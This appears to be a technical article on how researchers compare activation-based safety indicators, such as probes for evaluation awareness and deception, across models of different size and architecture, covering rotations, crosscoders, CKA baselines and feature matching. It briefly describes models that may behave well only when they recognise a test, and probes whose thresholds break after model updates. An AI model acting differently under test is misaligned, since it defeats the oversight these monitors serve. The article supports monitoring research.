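# Comparing Internal Safety Indicators Across AI Models of Different Size and Architecture

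## What an internal safety indicator is and why two models' indicators do not line up

An internal safety indicator is a number that researchers calculate from a language model's activations, the values the network computes between receiving text and producing the next word. Researchers use it to track a property that matters for safety, such as whether the model treats a conversation as a test or represents its own answer as deceptive. They want such indicators because behaviour can be misleading, since a model that recognises tests may behave well only during tests. Developers would also like to follow an indicator from one model to the next to learn whether a worrying property increases with model size.

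Suppose a team wants to know whether a large model distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones less strongly than a small model does. It trains a probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's activations, to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The probe scores 0.80 on the small model, and a probe trained the same way scores 0.70 on the large one. The score is usually the AUROC, the chance that a random test prompt gets a higher reading than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. With ten prompts of each kind there are 100 pairs, and a score of 0.80 means the test prompt gets the higher reading in 80 of them.

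The two scores cannot settle the matter, and one reason is mundane. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models with anything from 32 to a million labelled examples, and found that the score depends on both model size and the number of labels. For one type of probe, one model family (Qwen2.5) and one task (telling true statements from false), they fitted the error, 1 − AUROC, as

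E = F + (0.5 − F) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N), with F = 0.15 / N^0.22,

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters, D the number of labels and F the lowest error the model can reach. On this curve a model of 0.5 billion parameters gets to 0.80 with roughly 57,000 labels, while a model of 72 billion gets 0.70 if its probe has only about 330. Give the larger model the same 57,000 labels and it scores about 0.94. The apparent decline was a shortage of labels.

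Equal labelling effort removes that problem. A deeper one remains, because the two probes live in different spaces.

### Activations, directions and features

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each. Every layer reads from this list and adds its result to it. Researchers call this list the residual stream. The length of the list is the model's width, and the number of layers is the model's depth. Pythia-70m, a small open model often used in experiments, has a width of 512 and a depth of 6, so after each layer the word "audit" corresponds to a point in a 512-dimensional space.

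A direction in that space can represent a concept. The simplest way to find one is to take the average activation on one class of text and subtract the average on another. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) does this with 203 pairs of prompts to get a direction for evaluation awareness, a model's distinction between being tested and being in ordinary use. To measure the concept in a new activation, one multiplies the activation and the direction entry by entry and adds up the products. A linear probe does the same calculation with weights learned in training. The simpler of Wu and Wei's two probes has 3,584 weights on a 7-billion-parameter model, one for each dimension of the residual stream.

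A direction can also be used to change what a model does, by adding it to the model's activations or removing it from them. This is called steering. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) subtracted the mean activation on English tokens from the mean on tokens of another European language, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction v. They then set each activation's reading on v to z, the average reading on text in the target language, by replacing the activation h with h + (z − h·v)v. The model often answered in that language, although no prompt had asked for it.

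When researchers don't know in advance which directions to look for, they can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They call each entry, or the concept they take it to represent, a feature. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) used a dictionary of 24,576 entries for each layer of Pythia-160M, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Some of the resulting features respond only to a single punctuation mark or word ending, while others respond to a broader theme.

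A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, analyzed a two-layer transformer trained to check brackets. One component of the first layer counts the brackets still open, another finds the type of the nearest opening bracket, and the second layer keeps a flag set once any pair fails to match.

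### Why there are no shared coordinates

Training rewards a model for predicting text, and that goal does not determine which dimension carries which concept. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains that this is because every component reads from and writes to the residual stream through a matrix, so one can rotate the stream and undo the rotation inside the matrices.

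The algebra is short, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets it out for a single block. Let the block compute F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is any nonlinear function. Take a rotation Q, whose transpose Qᵀ reverses it. Feed in Qx instead of x, and replace W_in by W_in Qᵀ and W_out by Q W_out. The new block computes

Q W_out σ(W_in QᵀQ x) = Q W_out σ(W_in x) = Q F(x),

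which is the old result in rotated coordinates. The same change then passes through every block, and a theorem in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) establishes that the outputs of a whole language model stay identical. Swapping the order of the dimensions is a special case. One common component, LayerNorm, breaks the symmetry slightly, because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and so singles out the direction in which all of them are equal. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a 200-million-parameter model without that subtraction and rotated all its matrices at random. The change in its loss of about 3.02 was far smaller than the difference between two training runs.

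Some dimensions in real models do stand out from the rest. In a typical layer of their models, Elhage and colleagues found extreme values in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions. They tentatively attribute these to the Adam optimiser, which adjusts its updates separately for each coordinate. This makes a few dimensions unusual within each model, but it gives no reason to expect dimension 17 of one model to match dimension 17 of another.

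A two-dimensional example shows how two models' indicators can fail to line up. In model A, the first coordinate is 2 for test prompts and −2 for ordinary prompts, while the second represents something unrelated, such as whether the text is formal (1) or casual (−1). Model B is model A with its coordinates rotated by 90 degrees and its matrices adjusted to compensate, so the two models produce the same outputs.

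| Prompt | Activation in A | Activation in B | (1, 0) read in A | (1, 0) copied to B | (0, 1) read in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, formal | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Test, casual | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary, formal | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Ordinary, casual | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | −2 | 1 | −2 |

In model A, the direction (1, 0) separates test prompts from ordinary prompts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. When the same direction is copied into model B, it measures formality instead, so both classes get the same readings and the AUROC drops to 0.5. B encodes the test concept as strongly as A does, but along (0, 1). If the rotation between the models were 180 degrees, the copied direction would reverse the scores, ranking every ordinary prompt above every test prompt.

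In a wide model, the angle between two random directions is typically close to a right angle. The cosine of that angle is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and in 512 dimensions its magnitude is usually around 1/√512, or 0.04.

McCann measured how far real models differ in this way, using nine independently trained copies of Pythia-70m. For pairs of copies, McCann fitted the single rotation that best maps one copy's activations onto the other's. The average distance of these rotations from no rotation was 31.99, almost the same as the √(2 × 512) = 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. From the third layer onwards, an SAE from one copy, applied to another without correction, did worse than predicting the average activation. After the fitted rotation, it explained 85 to 99% of the variance.

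That recovery does not prove that the features mean the same thing, because random noise with the right mean and covariance already scored 94 to 98% at the inner layers of the bracket model. In Pythia, the rotation produced only moderate agreement in which tokens individual features fired on, raising average correlations from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44.

Models of different widths lack even the option of a rotation. A direction with 512 entries cannot multiply an activation with 768.

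Width also affects how much the directions for different concepts overlap. Models can represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that a language model has to fit more than fifty thousand tokens, plus any more abstract concepts, into at most a few thousand dimensions. The directions must then overlap, so a reading of one picks up some of the others. For n directions in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). With 50,000 directions, this lower bound is 0.044 at a width of 512 and 0.015 at a width of 4,096. A wider model can therefore give a cleaner reading of a concept even if it represents that concept no more strongly than a narrower model does.

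An indicator's reading also depends on the type of probe used. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an example in which two rarely active concepts share one dimension. A simple nonlinear decoder recovers both almost completely, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained. Most safety probes are linear, so a drop from 0.80 to 0.70 from a smaller model to a larger one could mean that the larger model stores the concept in a form that linear probes recover poorly.

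### Snapshots, sizes and families

How many of these obstacles apply depends on which models one compares. The easiest case is two snapshots of one model, taken at different points in training or before and after an update. Width, depth and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) usually stay the same, leaving only drift. Between step 3,000 and step 143,000 of one Pythia-70m run, McCann's fitted rotation measured 16.81, about half the distance between independent copies. This much drift was enough to make an uncorrected SAE useless.

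Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, report a real case similar to the opening example of 0.80 and 0.70. Their probe decodes which item a prompt has assigned to which name. When the probe was left unchanged across post-training snapshots, its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted on the later snapshot reached 0.792, so about half of the apparent decline came from using an outdated probe. Some types of probe hold up better across snapshots than others. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), which concerns forecasts of benchmark results during training, one type from an early snapshot kept an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final one, while another type fell from 0.67 to 0.56. SAEs are harder to compare because features are numbered afresh in each new SAE, and matching them afterwards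 is error-prone, according to *Learning to Read Out* (2026).

Models of different sizes within one family usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data but differ in width and depth. Claims that a property grows with scale rest largely on comparisons of this kind. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), for example, reports the contested finding that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size. Researchers first have to decide which layers correspond, and many match them by relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers. This is only a rule of thumb. When Chen and colleagues chose the best-correlated layer instead, layer 6 of 12 in GPT-2 small matched layer 10 of 24 in GPT-2 medium, whereas relative depth would have paired it with layer 12. The larger model can also represent distinctions that the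 smaller one lacks, and a larger SAE dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones.

Models from different families also differ in their tokenizers and training data. A word that is one token in one model may be three in another, in which case there is no obvious way to match token positions when comparing activations.

When two models differ in architecture, a component of one can lack a counterpart in the other. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) finds evidence that the expert handling a token is a poor guide to the concept involved, because each expert seems to specialise in a collection of unrelated fine-grained features rather than one coherent subject. Comparing the models' residual streams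 is safer, but their coordinate systems can still differ. For *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a small model of each type and learned one set of features for both. Many features counted as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine near zero, and the researchers concluded that the method overestimates what the models share. They may be right, but the models were trained separately from scratch, so their coordinate systems are unrelated and one should expect a cosine near zero even for a feature that both models have.

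Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, is a harder test. It carries information forward in a running state, whereas a transformer looks back at earlier tokens, and it has hardly any counterpart to a transformer's neurons. Wang and colleagues compared it with Pythia-160M by finding, for each Pythia feature, the Mamba feature that fires most similarly. The correlation averaged 0.74, compared with 0.76 for two Pythia models with different random seeds and 0.81 for two SAEs trained on the same model. Most of the mismatch therefore appears even between models with the same architecture. Mamba and Pythia were both small and shared a tokenizer and training data, which favours a match, so the result is only modest evidence that models converge.

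The circuits matched less closely. Both models have an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it, but Mamba often stores information about a token at the next position. A probe that reads the same position in both models could therefore miss the concept in one of them.

### Routes to a comparable indicator

The most direct remedy is to build a separate probe in each model and then rescale the scores. The models' coordinates don't need to match, because each probe works in its own model's space. This method requires labelled data and equal care for every model, plus some argument that the probes measure the same thing.

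Researchers can instead transfer an indicator using a map, a function learned to convert one model's activations into another's. Chen and colleagues run both models on the same text and fit h ↦ hP + b, where the matrix P has as many rows as the first model has dimensions and as many columns as the second has. Transferring a direction requires only P, because a direction is a difference between two activations and the constant b cancels in (h₁P + b) − (h₂P + b) = (h₁ − h₂)P. The second model needs no labels. However, a map from a narrow model can reach only as many independent directions as that model has dimensions, and Chen and colleagues tested their map only within model families. The language directions they transferred steered well for some languages and poorly for others.

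The remaining option is to learn joint features with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several models at once. Each feature has one activation value for a given piece of text and a separate direction in each model, so the models can have different widths. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies the idea to snapshots from one training run. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) extended it to models from different developers, after aligning their tokens, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they found a feature for alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions only in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism only in Llama. The comparison used 100 million aligned pairs of activations and a dictionary of 131,072 features.

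| Route | What researchers do | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build anew and rescale | Train a probe or direction in each model, then put the scores on a common scale | Labels and equal effort in every model; a common reference for the scale | The probes may respond to different properties |
| Carry over by a map | Fit a map between activations and send the direction through it | Activations from both models on the same text; a matched pair of layers; labels in one model only | The map may lose or distort the concept |
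| Learn joint features | Train one crosscoder on both models | Very many aligned activations; a choice of dictionary size | Standard training favours shared features and can hide real differences |

### Same concept, same scale, same effect

The claim that a property has weakened from one model to another depends on separate claims, any of which can be false on its own. One is that both indicators track the same concept, which high scores do not establish. Wu and Wei note that in many public safety datasets the label can be predicted from the wording alone, so one model's probe may detect harm while another's detects vocabulary. They avoided this problem by building pairs of examples that differ only in the words that determine the label.

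Another claim is that a given reading means the same amount in both models. AUROC can't test this because it depends only on the order of the readings. Adding 5 to every reading leaves AUROC unchanged, but a fixed alarm threshold then flags prompts that it used to let through. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, saw this happen with public model updates. They set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in their 18 main comparisons, so the probe still separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well as before, even though the scale of its readings had changed.

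Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations up to an explanation of what the network computes. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom of this scale, while a claim near the top requires an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. In practice, a model's behaviour can differ widely from what a probe reads in its activations. Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe could read the right answer from the activations of the open model gpt-oss-20B for 73% of the questions the model had answered wrongly.

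Interventions of the same relative size also have different effects on different models, and even on one model at different points in training. In the same work, the researchers steered Pythia-1.4B towards the correct answer by adding a vector half as long as the activation. This corrected 9 of 324 wrong answers at training step 1,000 and 239 of 298 at step 8,000. The steered layer differed between the two steps, which may explain part of the increase.

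## Measuring how alike two models' representations are

Safety indicators would be much easier to compare if models, as they improved, came to represent text in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is roughly what is happening. It proposes that neural networks with different architectures, training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Here, the shadows correspond to text and images.

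The idea had precedents. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi connected the early layers of one image model to the later layers of another through a learned map, and the combined network still worked well. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) found that wider networks learn more similar representations. Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. They then compared language models with image models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions, and found that the better a language model predicted text, the more its representations resembled those of the image models. They suggest this happens because few representations can serve many tasks at once, and larger models are more likely to find them.

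If the hypothesis holds, a safety concept found in one large model probably has a counterpart in another. But the evidence for it depends on how researchers measure similarity, and some common methods give larger models higher scores even when the models have nothing in common.

### Two measures of similarity

Coordinates differ between models, so both main measures compare relations between prompts. Researchers run the two models on the same n prompts and check whether prompts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

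Kornblith and colleagues introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. Put one model's activations in a table X, with a row for each prompt and a column for each dimension, and the other model's in a table Y. Subtract each column's mean. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Equivalently, CKA is the cosine of the angle between two n × n tables, one for each model, treated as long lists of numbers. Each table records the similarity between every pair of prompts, calculated by multiplying their activations entry by entry and adding up the products. The models can have different widths because both tables are n × n. Rotating a model's coordinates leaves its table unchanged. For models A and B in the earlier two-dimensional example, CKA is exactly 1, even though the test direction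 copied from A to B picked up formality.

An older family of measures, based on canonical correlation, ignores every invertible linear change of coordinates, not only rotations. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a measure gives the same score for any full-rank activations once the width reaches the number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts, for example, every pair of models of width 4,096 would get the same score.

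The other main measure is mutual nearest neighbours. For each prompt, it finds the k closest prompts in each model and calculates the share that the two lists have in common. The score is the average share over all prompts. It depends only on which prompts are neighbours, so the distances to them can differ between models without changing the score.

Huh and colleagues chose this measure, with k = 10, after CKA showed only a very weak trend. Their language and image models reached a score of about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10. They left open whether this score means poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

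### Width raises the score of unrelated models

Interpreting a score requires knowing its null baseline, the value the measure gives when there is no real relationship. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA's null baseline rises with model width.

The simplest case is one where both models have width d, and all activations are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each entry of YᵀX is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers. These sums average zero, but their squares average n. With d² entries, the expected numerator is nd². In XᵀX, the d diagonal entries have an expected square of n² + 2n and the other d(d − 1) entries have n, which adds up to dn(n + d + 1). Dividing the two gives

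null CKA ≈ nd² / (dn(n + d + 1)) = d / (n + d + 1).

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a more general formula that covers unequal widths and reduces to this one when the widths match.

| Width d | Null CKA, 1,000 prompts | Null CKA, 10,000 prompts | Null neighbour score (k = 10), 1,000 prompts |
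|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

This happens because unrelated activations are almost perpendicular in a space of many dimensions. Each n × n table therefore has large numbers on its diagonal, where each prompt is compared with itself, and small numbers everywhere else, so any two such tables look alike.

Murphy and colleagues found this problem when comparing image models with recordings of people's brain activity. When they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images, CKA did not change for MEG recordings and fell only slightly for fMRI recordings. A debiased version of CKA, which removes the contribution of the diagonal, correctly gave zero for the shuffled data.

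The distortion also inflates scores for models whose representations are partly similar. Suppose two models have a true CKA of 0.25 at every size. In the same random setting with 1,000 prompts, the expected score is about 0.62 at a width of 1,000 and 0.85 at a width of 4,000. A researcher who plotted these scores against model size would see the models appear to converge, even though their true similarity is constant.

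Real activations are less extreme, because most of their variance lies along relatively few directions. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal directions, the effective number of dimensions is (Σλ)² / Σλ², and for normally distributed activations this number replaces d in the formula. A model of width 4,000 with an effective dimension of 50 would have a null CKA of about 0.05 on 1,000 prompts. The baseline therefore can't be calculated from a model's specifications, though in practice it still tends to rise with width. Gröger and colleagues measured chance thresholds for pairs of real image models on the same 1,024 images and found a correlation of 0.88 between the thresholds and the models' combined width.

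This problem hardly affects mutual nearest neighbours. In an unrelated model, each of the other n − 1 prompts is equally likely to be among the k neighbours, so the share that match is k/(n − 1) on average, whatever the width. Huh and colleagues' score of 0.16 is thus about 16 times the chance level for a single pair of layers.

### Depth raises the best score

Researchers seldom know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so many compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score, as Huh and colleagues did for their language and image models. This inflates the score, and the inflation grows with the number of pairs. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 80-layer models have 6,400. If the scores for unrelated models were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of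 6,400 about 3.7. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations. Picking the best of many layers for a probe inflates its score in the same way.

Deep models also tend to be wide. Width raises the chance score of every pair, and depth then provides more pairs to choose from.

### Correcting the score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct both distortions with a permutation test, which measures how high the score gets when the correspondence between prompts is destroyed:

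1. Run both models on the same n prompts, score every pair of layers and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the order of the prompts in the second model, using the same shuffle for all its layers. Each activation from the first model now has a partner from a random prompt.
3. Score every pair of layers again and keep the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times, with a new shuffle each time.
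5. Pool the original score with the shuffled ones, sort them, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles this is the 191st of 201 values.
6. Calculate the calibrated score, (original − τ)/(1 − τ), and set it to zero if it is negative.

Suppose a pair of wide models scores 0.85 with a threshold of 0.82, and a pair of narrow models scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.30. After calibration, the wide pair scores 0.17 and the narrow pair scores 0.43, so the narrow pair now ranks as more alike.

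Researchers need to shuffle before taking the maximum over layer pairs. If they instead calibrate each pair separately and report the highest score, deeper models regain an advantage because they have more pairs to search. In simulations with unrelated models, Gröger and colleagues found that scores calibrated this way still rose with depth, while scores from the full procedure stayed flat. Debiased CKA has the same problem because it corrects for width but not for the search over layers.

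The test assumes that prompts are interchangeable. Safety datasets often break this assumption, for example by including many versions of one template. Shuffling such prompts freely destroys the grouping as well as the correspondence between the two models, so researchers need to shuffle within groups or swap whole groups.

### What survives the correction

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of language and image models with 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's ability, before and after calibration.

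| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Most of the apparent global convergence disappeared, whereas the convergence of neighbourhoods remained almost unchanged. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, but global similarity rose much less with ability. The researchers therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near one another. They called it the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. They also tried a version of CKA that responds only to the exact distances between very close items, and for most pairs it found no more similarity than expected by chance.

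*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global measures is misleading. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores the sizes of distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper separates these two factors with a global measure that ignores the sizes of distances. For each model, it builds a minimum spanning tree, the network that connects all the items with the smallest total distance, and then calculates the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, this share also rose with ability, and its rank correlation with the neighbour score across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

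They then made both measures sensitive to distance by giving less weight to shared links whose lengths differed. When a 10% difference in length cut a link's weight to about 0.39, the local and global scores fell to 39% and 35% of their original values. When a 1% difference had roughly the same effect, both fell to about 6%. The rise in scores with model ability also flattened at both scales, which is more informative than the lower scores because a stricter requirement always lowers them.

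This is good evidence that models agree more about which items belong together than about how far apart they are. The evidence for global convergence is weaker, because a minimum spanning tree always links every item to its nearest neighbour. At least half of its links are therefore local, and some of the 0.968 correlation comes from how the tree is constructed. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one kind of global structure.

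For safety indicators, the distinction between neighbours and distances matters more than the one between local and global, because probe readings and alarm thresholds depend on distances. The evidence that representations converge is weakest for distances. However, both studies compared language models with image or video models, so they don't show how closely distances agree between two language models.

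### Similar activations, different reasoning

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, asked whether language models with similar activations also reason similarly. They used 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Their main analysis covered the 14 smaller models and used activations from the last token of each prompt.

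The models' representations were more alike on problems that most of the models failed. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. The pattern was reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. For common sense, the difference was only 0.007. Usama and Chang suggest, based on a correlation, that hard problems spread a model's attention more evenly over the prompt, which makes activations less specific to each model.

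These CKA scores are uncalibrated, and each group had only about 200 problems. With 200 prompts and a width of 3,000, the random formula gives a null CKA of 0.94, which is higher than either average. The true baseline is probably far lower, but Usama and Chang do not report it. Their neighbour scores show the same pattern and are more convincing, at 0.645 for hard problems and 0.584 for easy ones, whereas chance would give at most 0.05.

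Similar caution applies to their finding that CKA was higher on problems where two models disagreed (0.951) than on problems where they agreed (0.906). The two sets of problems differed in size, and CKA has a higher null baseline on smaller sets.

Similarity also fell sharply in the later layers. The researchers split each model at the first layer from which a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They call this drop the generation gap, although the activations come from the prompt, before the model has generated any text. The size of the gap is uncertain, because a separate check in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers. If the gap is real, indicators of what a model is about to do may be hard to compare across models, since they may depend on the layers that differ most.

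Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness was right 66% of the time on another model, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the corresponding directions from a model's activations changed only 1.5% of its answers in one test and 5.5% in a larger one. They conclude that models share information about correctness but barely use it. That may be true, but a probe that beats guessing by three points has probably missed most of the relevant information, and removing the directions it found doesn't test whether models use the rest.

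Their comparison with untrained models shows a limit of the shuffling test. Models with random weights had a higher CKA than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612) and shared more neighbours (0.592 against 0.435). Chance can't explain the neighbour scores, which would be close to 0.01 for unrelated models. A likely reason is that prompts with similar wording get similar activations in almost any transformer. The shuffling test wouldn't rule out this similarity, because it is real even though the models didn't learn it. To find out which similarities come from training, researchers need untrained models as a second baseline.

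### Using similarity scores for safety indicators

A high calibrated score is a good reason to try a map between two models and can help researchers decide which layers to pair. But it is poor evidence that both models represent a particular safety concept, because CKA gives most weight to whatever varies most in the activations.

Suppose each model has two independent coordinates, one with values of 2 and −2 (variance 4) and the other with values of 1 and −1 (variance 1). The models share the larger coordinate, but their smaller ones are unrelated. CKA is then 4²/(4² + 1²) = 16/17, or 0.94. If the smaller coordinate in one model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, the other model can lack that distinction without lowering the score. If the models instead share only the smaller coordinate, CKA drops to 1/17, or 0.06, even though a probe for the test concept would work perfectly in both.

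The general argument for convergence is also weaker for safety concepts. It relies on training pressures common to all models, such as predicting the same kinds of text. But how a model represents its own situation, including whether someone is testing it, probably depends more on the later stages of training, which differ between developers.

The choice of prompts also affects the similarity score. As *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out, a representation depends on both the model and its input, so the models alone are unlikely to explain why two representations agree. A score calculated on Wikipedia captions may not hold for prompts about deception, so researchers should calculate it on the kind of text they will apply their indicator to.

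Even then, two models can score as similar without sharing the concept being studied. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariance cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state responds to two things, its activity alone does not settle whether it represents one of them, the other, or either. If every test prompt reads like an exam question, two models that detect only that wording will group the prompts the same way as two models that recognise tests. Matched pairs like Wu and Wei's can separate these cases, and transferring a direction from one model to the other then tests more directly whether they share the concept.

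## Matching features and circuits that were found separately in each model

Researchers who have a sparse autoencoder for each model can check whether a particular feature in one model has a counterpart in the other, which is a narrower comparison than a similarity score provides. They usually compare when the features fire rather than the features' directions, which lie in unrelated spaces.

### Pairing features by when they fire

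The procedure has five steps:

1. Run both models on the same text and record how strongly each feature fires at each token.
2. Correlate each feature of model A with every feature of model B.
3. Pair each of A's features with the one in B that has the highest correlation.
4. Discard pairs below a chosen threshold.
5. Read the passages on which the remaining pairs fire most strongly, to check that both features respond to the same thing.

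Write aᵢ for the activation of A's feature i at a token and bⱼ for the activation of B's feature j. The score of feature i is then

maxⱼ [ mean of (aᵢ − āᵢ)(bⱼ − b̄ⱼ) ] / (sᵢ sⱼ),

where the means run over all tokens, a bar marks a feature's average, and sᵢ and sⱼ are the standard deviations. Wang and colleagues, who used this score to compare Pythia with Mamba, call it the maximum pairwise Pearson correlation. It is 1 when two features rise and fall together exactly.

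Here is an invented example with three features in each model:

| | B: any test | B: multiple choice | B: apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: exam question | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| A: benchmark instructions | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| A: apology | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

B's general test feature is the best match for both A's exam feature and A's benchmark feature. With a correlation threshold of 0.5, all three of A's features count as matched. A stricter rule keeps a pair only if each feature is the other's best match, which leaves the benchmark feature unmatched. Researchers can also pair the features one-to-one by maximising the total correlation. This pairs the benchmark feature with B's test feature and the exam feature with B's multiple-choice feature, because 0.60 + 0.55 is more than 0.75 + 0.10. The exam feature's correlation with its match then falls from 0.75 to 0.55, although neither model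 has changed.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared SAEs trained from different random seeds and found that the choice of matching rule made little difference. Best-match and one-to-one pairing gave sets of matched features with an overlap of 0.978, where 1 would mean identical sets. The rule matters more when one dictionary divides a concept more finely than the other. Suppose model A's dictionary has two rare features for two kinds of test, which fire equally often and never together, and model B's has one feature that fires whenever either does. If all three always fire at the same strength, each of A's features has a correlation of about 1/√2, or 0.71, with B's. If A has four such features, the correlation drops to 0.5. A concept present in both models can therefore fall below the matching threshold. Random seeds and dictionary sizes also change which features an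 SAE finds, so even two SAEs trained on the same model do not match completely.

One way to handle split features is to keep every pair above the threshold and record whether the links are one-to-one, one-to-many or many-to-many. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) does this for features from different analyses of Reddit posts.

Correlation also requires both models to have an activation at the same place in the text. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared only models that share a tokenizer. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction by extending Jiralerspong and Bricken's token-alignment method. If one tokenizer keeps "1989" whole and another splits it into "198" and "9", the program adds tokens to the shorter window until both windows contain the same text,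 then keeps each model's activation at the last token of its window.

With four tokenizers, 93% of the windows closed after a single token in every model, and the aligned positions made up at least 91% of each model's tokens. The few failures involved very long numbers and scripts such as Khmer. Differences between tokenizers are therefore a minor obstacle for English text, although this method can miss a feature that fires only on the first part of a word.

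### Why the best match needs a random control

Picking the best match from many candidates produces some high correlations by chance, especially among rare features. Wang and colleagues compared each Pythia feature with about 590,000 Mamba features (24 layers with 24,576 each) on one million tokens. If every feature fired at random on five of those tokens, two features would have about 25 chances in a million of firing on the same token, and a single overlap would give a correlation of 0.2. About 15 of the 590,000 candidates would reach that level by chance.

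Chance matches are more likely when the text is shorter. Lan and colleagues used 30,000 tokens for their Pythia models and dropped pairs with a correlation below 0.1. They also required the two features to share a word among their five strongest activations, but a pair that activates strongly on the same token by chance can pass that test too.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* sets the threshold with a permutation test like the one for similarity scores, but shuffles each feature's activations separately. Rare features are more likely to match by chance, so the threshold should also account for how often a feature fires.

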